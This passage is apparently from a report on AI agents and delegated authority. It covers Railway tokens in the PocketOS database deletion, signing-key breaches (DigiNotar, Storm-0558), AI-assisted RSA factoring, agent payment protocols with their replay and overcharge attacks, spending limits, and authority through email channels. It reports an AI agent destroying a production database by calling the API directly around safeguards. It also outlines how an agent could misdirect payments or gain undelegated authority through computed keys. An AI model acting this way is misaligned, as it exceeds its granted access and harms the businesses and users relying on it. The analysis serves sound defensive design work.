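Railway did have another copy. Abdelwahab says it keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He also says the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable", a milder description than Crane's. By 27 April Crane was reporting that Railway had recovered the data, in a message that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces. Accounts written over that first weekend, including the one in the AI Incident Database, therefore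 wrongly describe the loss as permanent.

Crane also says that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab disputes this, saying that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment. PocketOS's token had account-wide access. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup screen didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

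Both have a point. A token that worked only in staging would have saved the database. But Abdelwahab lists three kinds of token, and as he describes them, they differ in where they work but not in what they can do there. Crane thought he had a token that could change the live system's domains and nothing else, but that kind isn't on the list. The closest option is a fourth, meant for outside apps, in which a user approves specific permissions.

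### What the provider changed

Railway's main change was to make deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already were. Previously, programs that used the API, including AI agents, had no time to reverse a deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April asked for it back, and an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how it presents the choice of token.

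Abdelwahab recommends that AI agents connect through a newer Railway service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The short-lived tokens are an improvement, since they leave nothing on the disk for an agent to find. But his claim that an agent can't go rogue there is too strong, because a fixed set of tools restricts an agent only while it uses those tools. The PocketOS agent got around Railway's existing safeguards by calling the API directly, and an agent that found an old account-wide token in a forgotten file could still do the same.

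The 48-hour delay doesn't change any of the arrows in the graph, but it makes one action at the end of a path reversible. This helps a lot when an agent deletes a volume. It doesn't help if the agent publishes the customer records instead, and it doesn't cover every way of destroying them. In another thread on the forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because the snapshot used to restore PocketOS's data was a safeguard against the deletion of whole volumes.

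## Signing keys and certificate authorities

The token in the PocketOS case gave access to one customer's account at one hosting company. A signing key can give access to far more, because its holder can make new credentials that other people's systems accept as genuine. The key is a secret number that fits in a small file.

### How a digital signature works

Anyone who wants to sign things digitally first generates two linked keys, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that they publish. Signing requires the private key, but anyone can check a signature with the public one.

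RSA, one of the most widely used methods, shows how this is possible. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, but the arithmetic also works with tiny ones:

1. The signer picks two prime numbers, 2 and 11, and multiplies them to get 22. She publishes 22 along with another number, 3. She then uses the primes to work out a private number, 7. She chooses 7 because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (2 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 10.
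2. Her software reduces the document to a short number called a hash. Changing even one letter of the document would almost certainly change the hash. Suppose the hash is 6.
3. To sign, she raises 6 to the power of 7, which gives 279,936, and divides by 22. The remainder, 8, is her signature.
4. To verify, the recipient raises 8 to the power of 3, which gives 512, and divides by 22. The remainder is 6. The recipient also computes the document's hash, gets 6, and accepts the signature.

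If someone had altered the document so that its hash was 9, the two numbers would not match. A forger would need the private number to sign the altered document. Finding it is easy here, since anyone can split 22 into 2 and 11 and repeat the signer's calculation. RSA is secure in practice because nobody knows how to split a 617-digit number, the size of a common modern key, in a reasonable time.

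### Why a stolen key works as well as the original

A verifier can use the document, the signature and the public key to establish that somebody used the matching private key, but not who used it or whether they had any right to. A thief who has copied the private key, the number 7, will get the same remainder as the signer.

A stolen password raises the same problem, but the thief still has to log in to the owner's system, which can record the login or require a second proof of identity. Someone who copies a signing key can sign on his own computer, so the owner's logs don't record it. The owner still has her copy of the key, so she may not notice the theft.

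### How millions of machines come to rely on a few keys

Browsers rely on certificate authorities, organisations whose signatures they accept as proof of who controls a website or key, because a browser can't hold the public key of every website in advance. A certificate is a signed statement that links a public key to a name such as google.com. The browser comes with a set of root certificates (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*). A root authority signs the certificate of an intermediate authority, which signs the website's certificate, and the browser follows this chain back to a root it already has.

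Browsers generally accept a certificate from any of these authorities for almost any website. Even if a bank chooses its certificate authority carefully, a criminal who gets a certificate in the bank's name from a different authority can still impersonate the bank.

Large login systems concentrate trust in much the same way. After a user enters her password, the login service gives her browser a signed token with her name in it. Her mail server checks the token's signature and never receives the password. Someone who holds the login service's signing key can therefore create a token for any user without knowing her password or having her phone. In the graph of permissions, the key has an arrow to every account whose server accepts tokens signed with it.

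### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It issued certificates for websites, for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and for Dutch government services. In 2011 an intruder took control of its issuing servers. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructs the attack.

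The intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June and by 1 July had reached the part of the network that held the servers that issued certificates. Those servers had no direct connection to the internet, but DigiNotar's firewall allowed many exceptions between parts of the network, and the intruder reached them through other machines. The intruder first succeeded in issuing a fraudulent certificate on 10 July. The investigators found that the intruder had gained control of all eight issuing servers.

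Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 fraudulent certificates, but there may have been more. The intruder had full administrative rights on the servers where DigiNotar kept its logs, and had tampered with the logs. The intruder could also have issued certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as legitimate ones. They therefore concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, including those that DigiNotar had issued properly.

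DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, after someone repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with the company's office records. It revoked the fraudulent certificates it knew about and hired a security firm, but it did not disclose the breach. It also missed a certificate that covered every google.com address.

The public found out 40 days later, on 28 August, when a Gmail user with an Iranian internet provider posted a browser warning on a Google support forum. An extra check that Chrome applied to Google's own sites had blocked the certificate. By then, attackers had been using the certificate for weeks to impersonate Google.

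DigiNotar's records showed requests from 298,140 internet addresses to check that certificate, 95% of them in Iran. The usual figure of about 300,000 affected users comes from this count. Hoogstraaten and colleagues call that figure a very rough approximation, since several people can share an address and one person can use several.

The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that still trusted the company did the same. DigiNotar formally reported the intrusion to the police on 5 September. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, little more than three weeks after the forum post.

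Withdrawing the certificates took longer in the Netherlands. The certificates for government services were not revoked until 28 September, and most of the remaining public ones not until 1 November. Even then, the Dutch tax administration's certificates were exempt, because it had taken extra security measures and accepted the remaining risk. Hoogstraaten and colleagues write that the impact of revocation varied with how people used the certificates, so each case needed its own assessment. The process was probably slow because so many public services relied on a company the government no longer trusted.

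### Storm-0558, 2023

In May 2023 an espionage group began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and several sources link it to the Chinese government. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major security incidents.

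The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. The key was Microsoft's own, although ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* describes the incident as the theft of a customer's signing key. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so, and it still worked in 2023. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when they stopped altogether after a major outage linked to the process. Microsoft had no automatic system to alert them when a key was too old.

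The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had set up a common service that listed the valid signing keys for both consumer and business accounts, but hadn't properly updated the software that developers used to check tokens. As a result, some applications, including business email, accepted a valid signature from either kind of key. The Board concluded that the stolen key could give access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

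The group used it on 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department's security staff, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. They had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that used a log of who had opened which emails. Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium service. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

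Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. On 26 June it realised that the tokens carried valid signatures but had not come from its own login system. According to the Board's timeline, however, Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June, two days before this discovery.

When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses but still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it had written publicly that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. It soon realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key and told the Board so in November, but it didn't correct the public statement until March 2024. Microsoft also suspects a connection to a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group entered its corporate network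 through the device of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. It has produced no specific evidence for that either. The Board could not rule out that the group took other keys.

### What the intruders held and what they could reach

| | DigiNotar | Storm-0558 |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruder controlled | Eight issuing servers and whichever signing keys were active on them | One consumer signing key |
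| Intended use | Certificates that customers had properly requested | Logins to consumer accounts |
| What it could reach | Almost any website, for browsers that accepted DigiNotar | Essentially any Exchange Online account |
| Known use | 531 certificates and an attack on about 300,000 internet addresses | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts |

In both cases, what the keys could do depended on what other people's software would accept. DigiNotar had no authority from Google to issue a certificate for google.com, but most browsers didn't check for that. Microsoft's consumer key gave access to a cabinet secretary's mailbox, though Microsoft had not intended it to.

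The Microsoft key was the more powerful of the two in one respect, because Storm-0558 could use its forged tokens from an ordinary server anywhere. A fraudulent certificate is useless unless the attacker can also get between a user and the real website. In Iran, attackers most likely did this by corrupting the servers that translate website names into internet addresses.

The group apparently used only a small part of its access. It may have had few targets or wanted to avoid attention. A key holder who wants to keep access has good reason to forge few tokens, since each one could trigger an alert.

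### What limits signing keys today

Organisations often keep important keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs documents internally and is built never to release the key. This makes copying the key much harder, but anyone who controls a computer connected to the module may still be able to use it to sign things. DigiNotar's staff used smartcards to activate the keys in its module, and the intruder could issue certificates only with a key that was already active.

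Some keys were evidently active, because the servers were automatically signing routine lists of revoked certificates. DigiNotar could produce almost no records of when staff had used the smartcards. The only reported exception was the card for certificates used in retail card payments, which stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion.

The same limitation applies to an AI agent. If the agent in the earlier build example sends its programs to a hardware module for signing, it can't take the key, but it can still have a harmful program signed. To prevent that, a person or a separate system would have to check the program before the module signs it.

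Regularly replacing keys, known as key rotation, limits how long a stolen key is useful. If an organisation replaces its key every *T* days and a theft is equally likely at any time, the stolen key works for *T*/2 more days on average. That is about six months with yearly rotation and about 15 days with monthly rotation. This assumes that verifiers stop accepting the old key on schedule and that the thief can't steal the next one.

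On Microsoft's original schedule, the 2016 key would have expired more than two years before the group used it. But rotating keys can disrupt service, as Microsoft's outage showed. Microsoft had already automated rotation for business accounts and planned to do the same for consumer accounts.

In a scope check, a verifier tests whether a key has authority over the thing it signed, as well as whether the signature is valid. Chrome's extra check on Google's sites was a scope check, and it exposed the DigiNotar attack. However, every verifier has to apply the check. Microsoft's rule that consumer keys were for consumer accounts didn't help where an application failed to enforce it.

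Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, came into use after DigiNotar. A certificate authority submits each new website certificate to the logs, which return a signed receipt, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack these receipts. Google can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. Had the logs existed then, its staff might have noticed DigiNotar's google.com certificate within days, even if DigiNotar had disclosed nothing.

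A log operator could try to remove an entry, so the logs use a structure called a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. Changing or deleting any certificate changes the final hash, which the operator has already signed and published. A browser or auditor needs only one hash from each level of the tree to check that a certificate is in the log. For a billion certificates that is about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

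These logs reveal a bad certificate but don't stop anyone from issuing it, and they help only if somebody monitors them. Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage from a bad one that nobody notices.

Login tokens have no comparable public log. Publishing them would reveal who logged in where, and signed tokens are useful because the mail server can check them without contacting the login service. Microsoft had to compare the forged tokens with its own system's behaviour to discover that it had not issued them.

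### Obtaining a key by computation

One of Microsoft's 46 hypotheses was that the group had a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. Nothing suggests that it did. But unlike most credentials, a signing key is something that anyone with enough computing power could in principle work out from public information. For RSA, this means factoring the public number into its two primes, as 22 factors into 2 and 11.

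Factoring records come mostly from a set of published challenge numbers. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September using the company's coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September using Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit primes, so anyone can multiply them and check the result.

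Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the agents adapted existing open-source factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs) and used idle machines. They didn't need a new mathematical method. The AI contributed engineering work that would otherwise have required scarce specialists, but both projects still relied on a person with access to a lot of hardware.

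The anonymous tracking site *Is RSA broken?* puts the 896-bit calculation at about 30 GPU-years, spread over as many as 2,048 GPUs for ten days. It estimates the work for larger numbers with the standard formula for the best known method on ordinary computers. For a number *N*, the work grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, or about 900 GPU-years. If the work divided evenly, 2,048 GPUs would finish in a little over five months and 10,000 GPUs in about a month. Real projects would probably take longer, because the final stage of the calculation is hard to spread across many machines. According to Ivezic, Weis concluded that many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets could now break 1024-bit keys.

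Breaking a 2048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number, or around a trillion GPU-years. Both figures are extrapolations, but the second leaves an enormous margin. The September records make 1024-bit keys unsafe against a well-equipped attacker but barely threaten 2048-bit ones. Browsers stopped accepting 1024-bit website certificates years ago, so the danger is mainly to old equipment and private systems.

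Better methods could reduce these margins faster than better engineering does. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, have made it cheaper to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures with them, though larger keys remain secure.

Signatures can sometimes be forged without the private key. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, describes an attack that forged 1024-bit RSA signatures this way, using 1,380 processor-core-years over more than five months. The attack works only on signatures without padding, the standard formatting that software adds before signing, so it doesn't apply to RSA as normally used.

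### The warnings of December 2026

Many newer systems use elliptic curves instead of RSA because their keys can be much shorter for the same expected security. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and conventional computers. The NSA notice cited discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

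In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies described the findings as no immediate threat to the public and withheld the details.

Neither company has named the affected systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told organisations to look for curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but didn't list RSA as a concern. It accepted 3072-bit RSA and P-384 as temporary measures. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, says he was briefed on the discovery and advises people to assume it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Valsorda's reading fits the NSA's wording better, but Prince may know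 something the advisory leaves out.

Google's response also points towards the 256-bit curves. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authority keys on P-256, the most common of these curves. Martin's *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (2026) notes that Google did not explain why it singled out that curve. Hurst found that about one in four unexpired web certificates was issued under an authority with such a key, although nearly all of those certificates will expire before the deadline.

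For now, the new rule covers the authorities' keys and not those of individual websites. Starting with the authorities is sensible because someone who computed an authority's key could impersonate almost any site, not just the one site that a website's key would allow.

An attacker who could compute a private key from its public key would get around several of the usual protections. A hardware module would offer no defence, because the attacker never touches the device. Rotation helps only if the calculation takes longer than the key's lifetime, and root keys often stay in use for many years. Certificate logs could still expose a forged certificate, but an attacker who could also compute the log's key could forge its receipt, which is itself a signature. An AI system that could do all this would gain authority that nobody had delegated to it, and the real owner's records would show no intrusion.

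The planned replacement for today's signatures is ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard. In November, Anthropic published separate results on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack in these results falls far short of breaking the standard. At the standard's current size, the attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical.

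Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only once a system no longer accepts any vulnerable key. Even if a bank adopted ML-DSA, an attacker who had computed an old certificate authority's private key could impersonate the bank to any browser that still accepted that authority.

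## Authority to make payments

If a payment instruction comes with valid credentials, a bank normally sends the money, whether or not the account holder wanted to pay. Companies therefore tend to divide the authority to pay among several people.

### The steps of a company payment

When the hospital in the earlier example buys gloves from a new supplier, its finance staff go through five steps. Someone creates a record for the supplier, including its bank details. Someone enters the supplier's invoice for payment. A manager approves it, a colleague releases the money from the hospital's account, and at the end of the month an accountant reconciles the bank statement with the hospital's records.

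| Right the AI agent holds | What it can do with that right alone | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Create or edit suppliers | Add a false supplier or change a real one's bank details | No money moves until someone pays an invoice |
| Enter invoices | Bill the hospital for goods that never arrived | Someone has to approve the invoice |
| Approve invoices | Pass a false invoice or hold up a genuine one | Someone else has to enter the invoice |
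| Release payments | Send approved payments early, late or, in a badly designed system, twice | It can pay only what others have approved |
| Reconcile accounts | Mark a wrong payment as correct | It can't move money |

An agent that can edit supplier records can misdirect a payment without entering, approving or releasing it. If the agent changes the glove supplier's account number, honest staff will process a genuine invoice and send the money to the wrong account.

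*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity and payments company ChainIT, describes a similar gap. Two managers may approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file the company later sends to its bank. The paper proposes attaching the approval to a hash of the exact payment, including the amount and destination, so that the approval doesn't cover an altered payment. It acknowledges that companies had this problem before AI agents existed.

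Combining rights also gives an agent more power. An agent that can create suppliers and enter invoices can submit a false invoice from a fake supplier, and needs only one careless approval to get it paid. If it can also approve and release payments, it can do all this without anyone else's involvement, which the two-person rule is meant to prevent.

### Limits per payment and in total

Suppose the hospital lets its agent pay up to $5,000 without review and sets no limit on the total. The agent can move $1 million in 200 payments, which takes three hours and twenty minutes at one payment a minute. It can also avoid review of a $12,000 invoice by splitting it into three payments of $4,000.

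An aggregate limit caps the total the agent can pay over a period. With a daily limit of $20,000, the agent can make only four $5,000 payments a day, so the same $1 million takes 50 days. The delay is useful only if somebody checks the payments during those 50 days. An accountant who catches the problem after 30 days may find $600,000 gone, while a weekly check would limit the loss to about $140,000.

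The period a spending limit covers also matters. *APEX* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents spend on online services, shows that losses within one budget period can't exceed the budget if the system checks every payment before settling it. But the budget renews each period, so if the hospital's limit resets at midnight, the agent can send $20,000 just before and another $20,000 just after. A rolling limit on spending over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

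Budgets for individual tasks have a similar weakness, because an agent with ten tasks and $20,000 for each can spend $200,000. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a rolling budget for the principal as a whole, from which all the tasks would draw.

Sometimes it helps to limit the number of payments as well as the amount. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a finance agent that has to make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an alternative recipient for each but allows only one change. She then decides to redirect the 12-unit payout, and the payment system can't yet verify her choice.

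A cap on the total redirected amount must be at least 12 units to allow the legitimate change. A compromised agent could then pay 12 units to the old recipient and redirect all three smaller payouts, sending 24 units to the wrong people. A limit of one redirected payment reduces the worst case to 16 units. The reduction was smaller in most tests. It was about 10% to 17% in simulated batches of 16 to 64 payments, and under 3% in another set.

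### Simultaneous payments

Limits can also fail when two requests rely on the same remaining budget. Say the hospital's agent has spent $15,000 of its daily $20,000, and two copies of it each request $5,000 at the same moment. Each check shows $5,000 left, so both payments go out and the total reaches $25,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that the recorded balance can still end at zero, which looks normal, because one update overwrites the other.

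*Token Budgets* (2026) reproduced the problem with three sub-agents that shared a budget for using a language model. In all 30 runs, they spent 69 units against a cap of 60. The fix was atomic reservation, which checks the budget and reserves the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt. With it, none of 30 runs exceeded the cap.

If money has been reserved for a payment and the bank's reply doesn't arrive, the payment may have failed, or it may have succeeded and only the reply got lost. Waiting longer doesn't show which happened, and returning the money to the budget too early could let the agent spend it twice. *TrustBound* (2026) takes a cautious approach. If an agent has claimed a $300 allowance from a $500 trip budget, ending the allowance doesn't return the $300 to the budget, because the agent may already have spent it. This keeps spending within the limit, but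 the company loses the use of some of its budget.

### How payment protocols encode authority

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The protocol relies on signed statements called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how a purchase works when the user is present:

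1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate, which authorises the purchase, and a payment mandate, which authorises payment for it. Both contain a hash of the merchant's record, so neither fits a cart with a different item or price.
3. The user approves both mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on conventional software and not on a language model. Her approval leads to the signatures.
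4. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment credential. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and its processor takes the payment.
5. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, each linked to its mandate by another hash.

A user who wants the agent to work alone signs open mandates instead. These contain the agent's public key and constraints such as a maximum price and a list of permitted sellers. When the agent finds a suitable product, it uses its own key to sign closed mandates for that one purchase. The other companies check these against the constraints, so the limits don't depend on the model obeying its prompt.

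The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, builds the limits on an agent's payments into the payment credential. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, explain that the merchant keeps the official version of the cart, while the agent's payment token expires and works only for a particular amount, currency, merchant and checkout session. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses more on identity. An agent signs its requests so that a merchant can tell an approved shopping agent from other automated traffic. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) describes the two protocols together as covering card checkout and agent identity.

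### Weaknesses and repairs

A valid mandate can do harm if a payment system accepts it twice. This can happen when an agent gets no reply and tries again, or when an attacker copies a mandate from a log. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) found that AP2's early specification did not require verifiers to accept each mandate only once, or to check strictly that it had reached the intended merchant.

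In the simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the repeated or redirected mandates. A second verifier also kept a register of used mandates and compared each request with the details in the mandate. It stopped every repeated or redirected mandate and added only about 3.8 milliseconds per request. But the first verifier lacked those extra checks by design, so the result doesn't show how a real payment company would have fared.

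Version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection receipt for the previous one. This rule relies on the agent to follow it, but the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists as a security requirement that verifiers reject repeated closed mandates and permit reuse of an open one only within its recurrence and budget limits. Verifiers would need to share their records to do this reliably, because otherwise two of them could each see the same open mandate as unused.

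Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rated eight as high in at least one type of deployment. Repeated mandates fell just short of that rating. The researchers found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they demonstrated the attacks on their own test system.

In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant writes in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. A second agent should object, but a software update has loosened its instructions. The user sees the $80 ceiling on the approval screen, believes the explanation and signs. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid. The proposed fix is for the approval screen to show the exact maximum, state that the mandate names no permitted payee, and reject both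 unless the user has explicitly authorised them. The attack works only if several things go wrong, including a mistake by the user, but it shows why a signature is weak evidence of what the user wanted.

Jiang and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of permitted steps that violate a stated property, to look for faults in the protocols' own rules. They found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies across four protocols, including ten in AP2 and five in ACP. For example, AP2's sample code compares merchants by name and website if their ID fields are blank, so a different merchant with the same displayed details can pass the check. One version of ACP's interface doesn't require a unique identifier for each request, so in their model a retry can charge the buyer and place the order twice. Making the identifier mandatory and storing the result with it removes the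 fault. They verified similar repairs for every case. The findings concern specifications and sample code, so they do not establish that live payment systems are vulnerable.

### Whether the money can come back

A limit caps how much leaves an account, but the final loss also depends on how much the payer can recover. A cardholder can dispute a payment, and the card issuer may then take the money back from the merchant. With a wire transfer, the sender's bank can ask for the money back, but it usually can't force the recipient to return it. Instant payments arrive within seconds and are generally final. Nobody can reverse a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer, though the issuers of some digital currencies can freeze the recipient's balance.

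The same limit therefore carries a different risk for each payment method. Suppose, for illustration, that a company recovers 80% of the money from mistaken card payments, 20% from mistaken wires and none from mistaken cryptocurrency payments. If an agent misuses a full $20,000 daily limit, the company loses $4,000 by card, $16,000 by wire and $20,000 in cryptocurrency. To keep the daily loss to $4,000 for each method, it would have to set the limits at $20,000 for cards, $5,000 for wires and $4,000 for cryptocurrency.

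Disputes may be harder to win when an agent made the mistake. Under US law, a consumer who gave the agent access to her account may be liable for what it buys, although the card networks' rules protect cardholders more than the law requires. AP2's mandates and receipts can help establish what she approved. But *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that the protocol doesn't define reimbursement or dispute resolution, and proposes a separate system to hold fees in escrow and settle claims.

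AP2 started with cards and other "pull" payments, in which the merchant collects the money. AP2's overview puts "push" payments, such as real-time bank transfers, and digital currencies on the roadmap. A $5,000 mandate would expose the user to a larger loss with these methods than with a card, even with the same wording.

Sellers can also go unpaid if they deliver before a payment is final. Jiang and colleagues examined x402, a protocol that software uses to pay for web resources, often in cryptocurrency. One of its payment options lets a seller deliver while the transfer is still pending, but the blockchain may later drop that transfer. Waiting for confirmation protects the seller but slows the purchase.

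### Payment rights in late 2026

On 17 September 2026 Mastercard launched a virtual card that an AI agent can use without asking the cardholder about each purchase. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that cardholders can cap the agent's spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval. Visa said it was still deploying its own product, and Meta's shopping agent, Muse, left the final approval to the user. *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in June Mastercard had introduced a service for payments between agents.

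Few shoppers seem ready to let an AI assistant buy without their approval. Sataua cites a survey in which 7% of US and British fashion shoppers said they would allow this under conditions set in advance. ACI Worldwide, a payments company, commissioned the survey, which covered attitudes to buying clothes, not what people already delegate. When asked who would be responsible for an agent's wrong or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard didn't name anyone and pointed to its record of the cardholder's instructions.

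The cryptocurrency figures are poor evidence of adoption, although they look far more impressive. x402 has reported more than 75 million transactions in a 30-day period. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that an interested party can inflate such counts almost for free, because an intermediary covers the transaction fees. The blockchain also doesn't show whether an AI agent, a person or an ordinary script controls a payment. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that x402's volumes had fallen materially by July, which raises the question of whether incentives had driven the early numbers.

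None of these figures covers company finance departments, where an agent with the right to release payments could move much larger sums. Work on the systems that banks use to pay each other is still experimental. Aldasoro and Desai's *From prompts to payments* tested a language model on a bank's cash management using written scenarios, without live money. According to Payment Expert's *IMF warns against ‘intelligent’ payments as AI agents gain ground* (2026), an International Monetary Fund note of April 2026 argued that agents may change how people initiate payments but that the core infrastructure should keep to fixed rules. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that regulators could require agent-controlled wallets to be registered and cap the value or volume of their payments.

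## Instructions that people follow

Spending limits restrict what software can do, but in most companies an employee will also send money because someone senior asked. People judge a message partly by the sender's apparent role, so whoever holds that role, or controls the channel its messages come through, can direct their work.

Suppose the hospital's operations director emails 2,000 staff and asks each to spend fifteen minutes updating a form. If they all do it, she has used 500 hours of labour. At $40 an hour, the hospital pays $20,000 in wages for that time, and she pays nothing herself. An AI agent that could send email from her account would get the same 500 hours with one message.

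### Position, competence and channel

People follow instructions for at least three reasons, which are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. One is the position of the person giving the instruction. For example, a nurse changes her shift because the ward manager told her to, even if she thinks the new rota is worse.

People also follow instructions from those they believe are competent. A nurse, for example, takes a pharmacist's advice not to combine two drugs, although the pharmacist isn't her boss. She has less reason to defer if she knows the drugs well herself.

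A hospital worker may also follow an instruction because it came through the official channel. When a task appears in the rota software, she assumes that someone with the right to assign it did so. She may therefore carry out tasks entered by anyone who can write to the software, whatever their position or expertise.

The channel is the easiest of the three for an AI agent to obtain, because access to it is just another permission. If an agent working under an employee's account can send messages, colleagues will assume the employee wrote them.

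An agent doesn't need to be persuasive for people to follow these instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI systems can persuade people very well, but persuasion depends on the argument, and staff don't need an argument to follow a shift change from the ward manager.

### The nurses and the telephone

In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment in which a stranger gave orders by telephone, with no authority except the position he claimed. A researcher calling himself Dr Smith, from the psychiatry department, phoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He asked each to find a drug called Astroten and give a patient 20 mg, though the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes.

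According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of 22 nurses set out to give a patient a drug after a "Dr Smith" ordered it by telephone, although hospital rules did not allow staff to give medication on a telephone order and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before they reached the patient.

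Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. Most of this group were students, and nobody was pressing them over the phone, so the comparison is loose. It still gives employers some reason to doubt staff who say they would never fall for such a call.

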